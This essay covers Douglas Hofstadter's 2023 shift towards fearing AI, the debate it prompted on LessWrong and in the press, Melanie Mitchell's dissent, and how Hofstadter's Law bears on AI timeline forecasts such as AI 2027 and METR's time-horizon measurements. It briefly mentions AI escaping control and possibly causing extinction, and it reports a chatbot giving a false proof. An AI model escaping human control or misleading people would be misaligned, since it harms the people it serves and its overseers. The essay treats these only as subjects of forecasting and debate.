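Amy Jo Kim asked Hofstadter in *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode of the podcast Getting2Alpha, which ideas from GEB mattered most to people now entering AI. He chose the book's question of when symbols have meaning. In the 1960s he had written a program that strung random words into grammatical sentences. Its words meant nothing, because nothing connected them to the world. He had come to think that symbols acquire meaning when they track real things consistently over a long time. Chatbots still made absurd mistakes, and he had recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form $3n+1$ is odd, which fails at $n=1$. But their words tracked the world well enough that he felt he had to grant them meaning. He reasoned that if they had meaning, they had ideas, and so were thinking and had some degree of consciousness.

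The first step is the easiest to defend, since anyone can check how often a model's statements are true. The last step depends on Hofstadter's theory that thinking and consciousness occur together, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that theory.

Hofstadter said he had grown up with computers that failed over a single typing error, and making anything so rigid behave like a mind had seemed a very remote goal. Machines had since mastered chess, Go, translation and poetry at an accelerating pace. He now expected AI to eclipse humanity soon, but wavered between five years, twenty years and having no idea when. He thought AI might become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He said it was unclear whether our creations would destroy us, but that this was "certainly conceivable". He thought it might be all right for humanity to hand over to its successors if the change took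 hundreds of years. He compared AI to fire and feared we might already have set the forest alight.

Hofstadter was "completely surprised" that a language model, in which signals travel in only one direction, could think deeply. This was the closest he came to explaining which of his ideas had failed, since his theory of the self depended on loops.

On LessWrong, a commenter replied that a language model does have a loop, because it generates text by feeding its output back in. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If $f$ is the network and $x_1,\dots,x_t$ are the tokens so far, then it picks the next one by

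$$x_{t+1}\sim f(x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

and adds it to the input for the following step. Within $f$, signals only go forward, through a fixed number of layers $D$. But because the last token depends on the first, a model that writes $T$ tokens can perform up to $D\times T$ layers of computation one after another. Another commenter traced Hofstadter's surprise to GEB's chapter on the difference between programs whose loops must stop after a number of steps set in advance and programs whose loops may run on indefinitely, which can compute more. A single pass through a language model is of the first type. When the model writes at length, it comes much closer to the second.

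Commenters disagreed about how much information the loop carries. One estimated 16 bits per step, about enough to choose one token out of 65,000. Another objected that the model also keeps its internal results for every earlier token, which can amount to gigabytes. Both are right, but they describe different routes. Later steps can look up the stored results, but only to carry them further up the layers, and the model never revises them. A conclusion reached in the top layer can get back to the bottom only through the chosen token. As one commenter noted, it is therefore a bad idea to ask a model to answer yes or no first and explain afterwards, since it has to give its answer before it has used the loop.

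The reply shows that Hofstadter was surprised partly because he had pictured a single pass rather than the whole process. But it doesn't restore his theory of the self, because a loop through written text is still very different from a symbol for oneself that shapes what one does next. Aaronson doesn't count such a loop as self-reference at all.

### From LessWrong to the New York Times

gwern posted excerpts from the interview on LessWrong within days. Many people, gwern wrote, had treated Hofstadter as a trustworthy authority when he criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, so his latest comments were of considerable interest. This is a fair challenge to anyone who had relied on his judgement, since they could hardly ignore it now that it had changed. It has no force against people who had never relied on him.

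Few of the LessWrong readers who replied needed persuading. One found it "morbidly gratifying" to see more people come to share their feelings about AI, and another praised Hofstadter for admitting a mistake about his most famous work. The clearest change of mind came from a third reader, who had assumed that Hofstadter considered the mind impossible to understand but withdrew this after gwern posted passages from his earlier writing and from Mitchell's book. Gwern concluded from the same passages that Hofstadter had been saying things like his 2023 remarks in private for at least a decade.

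A post on the EA Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, used the interview to show that Hofstadter now held beliefs similar to those of many people working on AI risk. Its writer thought he was expressing them publicly for the first time, though Mitchell had published Hofstadter's fears four years earlier. The writer had majored in computer science because of GEB and now worked professionally on the dangers Hofstadter was describing. The writer also tried some of the questions that had stumped GPT-3 on its successor, GPT-4, which answered them correctly. This test is better evidence about capability than Hofstadter's opinion because anyone could repeat it. Nobody commented on the post, so it is hard to tell whether it persuaded anyone.

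The press made him sound more certain. On 4 July, The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) said, under an earlier headline, that the "AI doomers" were gaining a prominent figure. It reported that he felt humanity would soon be rightfully obsolete. He had told Kim that he didn't want to say humanity deserved this, but that it almost felt that way. The article also gave some reasons to doubt him, including a survey in which only four of 22 leading AI experts believed that AI could end the world.

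Five days later, The Decoder added an update because Hofstadter had published an essay in The Atlantic that sounded quite different. Someone had asked GPT-4 to explain, in his voice, why he wrote GEB. He called the result "a travesty from top to bottom" and was baffled that so many insightful people, including friends of his, let opaque systems do their intellectual work. In the essay, he warned that people would come to trust confident machines with no experience of the world outside text, and that this would undermine the idea of truth on which society depends. Gwern found the interview so unlike Hofstadter's writing in The Atlantic that it briefly seemed it might be a deepfake.

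Hofstadter's two fears are compatible, since one is about people trusting bad systems now and the other is about much better systems later. But his accounts of what the current systems were doing conflict. He told Kim that he had to start assigning meaning to the systems' words, whereas in the essay he described a chatbot as "chatting randomly away at dazzling speed". Anyone who cited only the interview that summer made his change of mind look more complete than it was.

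David Brooks, a columnist at the New York Times, saw a headline about Hofstadter's change of mind in an AI newsletter, listened to the podcast and called him. Brooks usually discounted technology executives who predicted human-level AI because he thought they did not understand how deep the human mind is, but he couldn't say that about Hofstadter. Hofstadter told him that intelligence is the ability to find the essence of a situation, usually by analogy. For example, if you tell a columnist that you never read his column, and he replies that he didn't want you to read it anyway, you will think of sour grapes. Hofstadter said that AI could not reliably do this two years earlier, but now did it all the time.

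Brooks replied that the models were piggybacking on human thought, because they learned from what people had written and not from living. By the end of his column of 13 July, he still thought that AI was a tool and not a mind, but he believed it "a lot less fervently than I did last week". Among the people who passed the interview on, Brooks offers the best evidence that it shifted the opinion of someone who had disagreed, in his case about whether machines can think.

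Later that year the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Hofstadter's friend and co-author, discussed Hofstadter's change of mind on the podcast Theories of Everything, and an account called AI Safety Memes circulated an excerpt. Dennett was influential in his own right, but the excerpt doesn't show that Hofstadter's interview persuaded him, because he had already signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023 that calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war.

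Hofstadter does not appear to have signed the statement. His name is missing from the signatures displayed on 31 May 2023 and from the hundreds displayed on a later version of the page. This isn't conclusive, because the page has a button for showing more names. But Chalmers, a former student of Hofstadter's, and Dennett are both near the top, and the organisers would probably have put Hofstadter near them. He may have declined, or nobody may have asked him. Nothing he told Kim conflicts with the statement.

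### What a sceptic's reversal can show

Hofstadter's change of mind could count as evidence for two claims: that AI will soon match or exceed human intelligence, and that AI of that kind would be catastrophic. If we ignore catastrophes caused by weaker systems, then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{capable AI})\times P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{capable AI}).$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of such AI within twenty years, and a 10% chance that it would be catastrophic. If Hofstadter persuades them to raise the 30% to 50%, their estimate of the risk rises from 3% to 5%. His change of mind about capability is therefore evidence about danger, but only because it makes such AI seem more likely to arrive in that time. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand would go from 0.03% to 0.05%, and would still have no reason to worry.

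Hofstadter gave his listeners almost no reason to revise the second figure. He said that extinction was conceivable, which few people deny, but he did not say what a superhuman AI would want, how it might escape control, or why safety research would fail. Yudkowsky has argued about all three at length. Hofstadter's comparison of humans to cockroaches is slightly more of an argument, since it suggests that much more intelligent beings might not care about us. But people have not managed to wipe out cockroaches, and the image mainly conveys our insignificance.

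Hofstadter's opinion on the first figure was surely sincere, since he was giving up a position he had defended for decades and doing so made him miserable. But sincerity does not make someone a good forecaster, and he had been wrong about chess and, by his own account, about how long AI would take. He also had no inside knowledge of the models, so people already impressed by GPT-4 would be counting the same evidence twice if they updated again because it had impressed him. His opinion was most useful to people like Brooks, who had not looked closely at the models and doubted that those who had done so understood minds.

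### Mitchell's disagreement

Mitchell heard Hofstadter's fears long before the podcast audience did, and she interpreted them differently. After the 2014 meeting, she wrote that he was afraid intelligence, creativity and perhaps consciousness would prove too easy to produce, reducing what he valued most in people to a "bag of tricks". He told her that if a small chip could trivialise minds like Chopin's or Bach's, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about. By her account, he was not afraid of AI becoming too smart or too malicious.

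Mitchell's reading explains his horror of EMI, which threatened nobody's life, and much of what he said in 2023. He told Kim that the mind might be less complex than he had imagined when he wrote GEB, and that this made him feel diminished. But her reading is incomplete even for 2014, when he also said that computers might supersede us and make us relics. By 2023 he openly allowed for extinction too, although he said far more about humans being eclipsed than killed. People who quoted him in support of warnings about extinction were relying on a sentence or two. The 2023 interview remains his best-known statement about AI risk. His 2025 book, *Ambigrammia*, is about ambigrams, words drawn so that they can be read in more than one way.

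In 2014 Mitchell thought that human-level AI was more than a century away. In a 2022 podcast she said that Kurzweil's forecasts relied on the exponential growth of hardware, but that software and our understanding of intelligence had not grown exponentially. She also cited a failed American military programme to reproduce the intelligence of a cat. gwern replied that she seemed to mean a 2008 chip project whose budget of about $5 million was far too small to show what neural networks could do.

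Progress in AI has since weakened her argument about software. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), recorded in July, she said "I never would've dreamed it" about how far AI had come just by training on huge amounts of human language and images. An AI had recently solved the unit distance problem, a longstanding question from the mathematician Paul Erdős, by combining two parts of mathematics in a new way. She agreed that this was creative, and wanted to know how many wrong paths the AI had tried first and how it had recognised the right one. She also wants researchers to run controls like those psychologists use. In one case, an AI that seemed to reason well about scientific diagrams could still answer the questions without being shown the diagrams.

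Mitchell was as surprised as Hofstadter by what the models could do, but she does not share his fear. She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that some of the most famous voices in AI were simply wrong. She complained about people who describe AI systems as sentient, devious and scheming, and about politicians who make policy on that basis. She said science fiction has primed us to take extreme scenarios more seriously than we perhaps should. She still thought that language models lacked the models of the world they would need to handle new situations. She worries, as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum did in the 1960s and 1970s, that people will trust machines too much, hand over control to them, and let them do too much of their thinking.

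Weizenbaum's worry about control overlaps with AI risk as Yudkowsky describes it. In both, people lose control of something important, though for Mitchell this happens mainly because they give it away. Her complaint about language also doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because a system can do harm without being sentient or devious, just as Deep Blue beat Kasparov without wanting to humiliate him.

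## Hofstadter's Law in AI forecasting

Hofstadter's Law comes from a joke about computer chess in GEB. In the early days of computer chess, Hofstadter wrote, people thought a computer world champion was ten years away, and ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. He took this as evidence for his law: "It always takes longer than you expect", even when you allow for Hofstadter's Law. Programmers adopted it as a comment on their own deadlines. In debates about AI timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, people now cite it as a reason to predict later dates.

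### Why the law gives no date

Suppose a team plans to finish a program in 12 months. Someone remembers the law and adds half, which makes 18. But the team now expects 18 months, having allowed for the law, so by the law the work will take longer than that. Adding half again gives 27 months, then 40.5, and after $n$ corrections the estimate is

$$12\times 1.5^n$$

months, which grows without limit. Smaller corrections don't help. If the team adds 6 months, then 3, then 1.5 and so on, the total approaches 24 months, but then 24 is the estimate and the law applies to that too. No finite number satisfies it, so taken literally the law yields no forecast at all.

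Hofstadter's joke is close to a real psychological finding, the planning fallacy. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in 1979, the year GEB came out, as people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take even when they know that similar tasks ran late. In 1994 the psychologist Roger Buehler and two colleagues published a study in which students predicted when they would finish their theses. The average prediction was 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. The students actually took 55.5 days on average, about a week longer than their worst-case prediction. The finding is limited to people's forecasts of their own work, and outside observers tend to overestimate how long other people's tasks will take.

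The usual remedy is reference class forecasting. The planner sets aside the details of the plan, finds similar projects that have finished, and measures the ratio of actual to planned time. For the students, the ratio was 55.5/33.9, or about 1.64. If theses were the right comparison for the 12-month program, the team should expect it to take just under 20 months. They should not add a second correction, because the ratio already includes whatever allowances the earlier planners made and how far those fell short.

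### Adding years or multiplying them

Three forecasters argued about the law in *AI Timelines* (2023), a written dialogue on LessWrong. Each estimated how long it would be until AI had a 50% chance of being able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI said four years, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy said 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch said 40.

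One objection to Kokotajlo's timetable was that it left little room for Hofstadter's Law. The host's summary attributes this objection to Erdil, but the replies suggest that Cotra raised it and Erdil then said it also applied to his disagreement with her. Kokotajlo thought the real dispute was about the size of the correction. Cotra and Erdil seemed to want to multiply the whole forecast, whereas he would "add three years". The reply was that multiplying is the right way to lengthen any forecast, unless there is a strong field-specific reason not to.

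Kokotajlo reasoned that the law is basically the planning fallacy, so it applies to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps. Nobody halves the slope of a Moore's law graph, which shows the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to allow for Hofstadter's Law. He thought the scenarios in which AI came soonest were more like plans and the later ones more like extrapolated trends, so he had doubled only the short timelines. He could easily imagine the milestone in 2025, two years away, so he put his median at 2027. Adding another 15 years seemed very implausible to him.

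He also admitted that he had committed the planning fallacy about the AI companies, which had been slower than he expected to pursue the fastest route. Cotra had noticed the same slowness from outside. The products she had pictured for 2021 arrived in 2023, which she attributed to the amount of detail involved in making anything work.

In the comments, one reader said that people often add time to a forecast to cover unknown unknowns. Someone replied that this confuses unknown unknowns with the planning fallacy. Unknown unknowns should widen a forecast in both directions, since unforeseen factors could speed things up as well as slow them down, whereas the planning fallacy is a bias in one direction. The reader had worked in civil engineering, where the surprises were mostly bad. Someone answered that this was the planning fallacy, which is a fact about how people forecast and not about the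 world.

That last reply goes too far. Suppose a bridge needs two parts, each equally likely to take 10 months or 14, independently of the other. The bridge has to wait for the slower part, so three times out of four it takes 14 months. A planner who knows the odds for each part and allows the average of 12 months will usually be late. Now suppose two laboratories are pursuing the same result with the same odds. The result arrives when the faster one finishes, so three times out of four it takes 10 months. Even when forecasters are unbiased, work that needs every step to succeed tends to run late, and work that needs only one of several attempts to succeed tends to run early. AI progress involves a good deal of both kinds of work.

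Erdil's median scenario in *AI Timelines* had AI perhaps winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, but AI reached gold-medal standard in under two. A later reviewer of the dialogue found that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's scenario, but thought Kokotajlo's forecasts for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive.

### The AI 2027 forecasts

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* how AI might automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence within about three years. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, each continuing from the last. Kokotajlo had said that this kind of forecast was open to the planning fallacy, though they also drew on trends. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex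 Ten, disclosed that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one.

Steve Newman, who writes for the blog Second Thoughts, published a critique that month that used Hofstadter's Law as a prior, a belief held before weighing the details of a case. On this view, readers should expect a scenario with so many stages to run late unless its arguments are strong enough to overcome that expectation. For example, if such scenarios were equally likely to run on time, take twice as long or take four times as long, the median for a two-year forecast would be four years before anyone examined its contents.

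This is a sensible use of the law, but the law gives only the direction of the correction, not its size. The ratios of actual to predicted time have to come from past cases, and no project to build superhuman AI has been finished. Old forecasts are a poor substitute. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AI would match the human brain around 2010, so if that happens in 2027, it will have taken about 1.8 times as long as he predicted. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, both predicted around 2000 that it would happen in the late 2020s, and they may be right. But people remember these forecasts partly because they have aged well.

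A better ratio comes from grading the scenario's own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, 12 months of predicted progress takes about 18 and a half months, a measured overrun close to the half that the imaginary team added to its program. But progress varied widely across the quantities. A critic quoted at Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's contribution to research speed had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction had pulled the average up. The reply was that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's predictions.

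By then the scenario's dates had already changed once. In December 2025 the same team released a new model of AI progress. Its median date for a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of a company's best programmers far faster, was 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old model. In a like-for-like comparison the delay was about five years. About two years of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding, partly because the old model had neglected diminishing returns and contained a bug. About a year each came from revised estimates, from slower growth in computing power and staff, and from the computing power that experiments need. These changes to the model contributed more to the delay than new evidence about AI did.

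Eli Lifland, a co-author, then moved his personal median for automated coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he might have missed and for data shortages. He had made a similar adjustment to the old model's result and was glad he had. Kokotajlo added a year to his own median. These corrections are in the spirit of Hofstadter's Law, but they are finite, and each man explained the reason for his.

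In 2026, however, the forecast dates moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that the length of tasks AI could handle was doubling faster. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length needed for automated coding from three years of human work to one, because a new model had impressed him. In a simple extrapolation where task length doubles every four months, that judgement alone moves the date about six months earlier.

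*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the forecast dates slightly earlier again. The largest surprise came in November, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the probability of a speed-up that large by then had been below 4%. They all now expected that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

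METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Still, the direction of the revisions is a problem for anyone who applies the law as a rule. Let $p_t$ be the probability you give today to AI reaching some milestone by a fixed date. If your beliefs are coherent, then

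$$E[p_{t+1}] = p_t,$$

which means that you can't expect to be less confident tomorrow, because you would then have reason to be less confident now. Hofstadter's Law describes a forecaster who always ends up moving the date back and never learns to do so in advance. The authors of *AI 2027* looked like that forecaster in December 2025, and in 2026 they made three revisions in a row towards earlier dates.

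### Schedules and trends

Larger groups of experts have also brought their dates forward. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey on when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in the previous year's survey. The expected wait therefore fell from 38 years to 24, whereas the predicted chess champion had stayed ten years away for a decade. Forecasts don't always move earlier, however. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a small panel of researchers, surveyed again in 2019, had moved their date for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076. This change was not statistically significant, and forecasts for several nearer milestones became earlier. These surveys record changes of opinion, and Hofstadter changed his because AI had advanced much faster than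 he expected.

METR's measurements allow a more direct test. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined an AI's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the AI completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that it was doubling every seven months. Extending that trend to February 2026 gives

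$$1\times 2^{11/7}\approx 3\text{ hours}.$$

Someone who doubled the doubling time to be safe would have predicted under two hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released that month. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the low end is above the plain extrapolation, so a Hofstadter correction would have made the forecast worse.

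Cotra thought her own forecast had failed in the same way. In January 2026 she had guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the older trend implied. By March she considered this much too low and thought the horizon would pass 100 hours, if it could still be measured. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from the same year, put the growth at about tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to expand a newer kind of training. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities AI research depends on were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

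A trend in test results is useful for forecasting only if it connects to the thing being forecast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's own update found a similar weakness in judgement when METR asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

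Kokotajlo's distinction between plans and trends holds up, but these forecasts contain both. Task lengths, computing power and revenue are measured quantities, and the lateness of software projects is no reason to halve their projected growth. The growth may well stop, but a forecaster should have a reason for expecting that, such as a shortage of chips. The step from test results to replacing a company's researchers is much more like a project and should include an allowance for delay, since it needs many things to work together, including the judgement that METR found lacking.

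The August update gives a good example of why. It added the time it takes to retrain a model before it can benefit from a new discovery, which its authors had previously left out. Building work runs late because of ordinary omissions like this, and including the step made the fastest routes to superintelligence less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the authors, suspected that there were other omissions, and gave each simulated run a 25% chance of having to take at least six months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything.
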